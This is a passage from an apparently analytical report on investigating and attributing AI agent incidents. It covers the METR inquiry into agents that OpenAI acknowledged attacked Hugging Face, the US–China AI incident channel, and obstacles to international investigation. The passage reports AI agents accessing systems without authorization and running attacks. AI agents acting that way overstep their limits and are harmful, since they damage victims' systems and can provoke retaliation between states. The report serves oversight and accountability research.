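| **A model for reruns** | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents | The experimental model that ran nearly all the others |
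| **Investigators both sides trust** | Two independent research groups that OpenAI invited | Anyone whom the victim or another government had chosen |
| **Proof of ownership** | OpenAI's admission and its match with Hugging Face's evidence | Nothing important |

OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and could have refused them access. An inquiry on those terms was enough for Hugging Face, whose chief executive already believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have been most interested in questions the inquiry didn't cover, such as how OpenAI had trained the agents and whether any American agency had been involved. Chinese officials could have accepted every finding METR published and still suspected a deliberate attack.

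### What the US–China incident channel covers

The United States and China have agreed to set up a way of contacting each other about AI incidents, which seems to be all they have agreed on the subject so far. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the presidents' summit later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents going out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

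On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "SI", but China's otherwise similar account used "AI" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

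In announcing the channel, the White House left out most of what an investigator would want to know, including which agencies would run it and when it would open. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

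Neither government has published much more since. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that China was ready to keep talking but wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Bessent said on 10 November that the direct channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods of testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

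Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the talks (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The next AI dialogue, under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, was due on 27 November (the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). There seems to be no public account of its results.

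Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a commitment to investigate an incident, share logs or accept responsibility. The researcher Christopher LaRoche welcomed a hotline but thought it unclear how either side would assure the other that an incident was not a deliberate attack (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The governments may not even know whether they have anything to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested a likely trigger would be an agent accessing computers in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental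 attack that shuts down a hospital.

An older agreement, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, went further. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The side that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. A similar promise about AI agents would require a government to acknowledge that an agent was its own and to help stop it.

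A channel could produce evidence of responsibility even if it had no rules about it. A state that has ordered an attack is unlikely to warn the victim in time to stop it, or to hand over the passwords its agent is using. An early and useful warning therefore suggests an accident, whereas a claim of accident made after the damage is complete would be nearly worthless as evidence. OpenAI called Hugging Face a week after the attack had ended, but still identified credentials that needed cancelling. To give an early warning, a government would have to know what its companies' agents were doing, which relates to Triolo's point about reporting.

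### Secrecy, vetoes, capture and delay

Neither government will want the other's experts near its most capable models. When Bessent described the agreement on military AI, he also said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. Washington had just tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. The matching procedure avoids part of this problem because it reveals only what the victim has already seen. Reruns pose a greater risk, because an inspector who watched a model attack a network might learn new ways to attack one. A neutral team could report only the number of harmful runs, but both governments would probably still refuse access to their military models.

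A Security Council veto ended the joint UN and OPCW team, and vetoes would be an even greater obstacle here because the United States and China both have one. OPCW members got round the veto by voting in their own organisation, and the MH17 countries formed a group. Either method could work for AI accidents, but only by leaving out the accused. Washington and Beijing could instead agree privately on a small joint team that reports facts but cannot name a culprit. It would lack the power that made the Investigation and Identification Team useful, but the two governments would be more likely to accept it.

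Developers could also gain too much influence over the investigators. RAND's proposal relied on private-sector members, and Microsoft, which sponsored it, now both sells AI and investigates hackers. A company like this might be a victim in one case, a witness in another and a suspect in a third. In the European exercises by Shamir and colleagues, officials depended on the developer for information and saw public funding and government contracts as a way to obtain more. An investigating body could also exclude anyone with ties to the company concerned and get records directly from the victim. METR's team could do neither, because it worked from OpenAI's data at OpenAI's offices.

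Delay is the hardest objection to answer. The Investigation and Identification Team published its first findings three years after the attacks they concerned, and the Dutch court took more than eight years to convict anyone over MH17. RAND's players had only days to decide how to treat China. Shamir and colleagues report that their players also found international negotiations too slow once a crisis had begun. A body set up in advance could at least collect hashes and victims' records on the first day and run the matching procedure within hours. If a developer came forward, that might be enough to stop a government from retaliating against the wrong country. If nobody came forward, the investigators would have a detailed account of the attack but no one to attribute it to, as Hugging Face did on 16 July.
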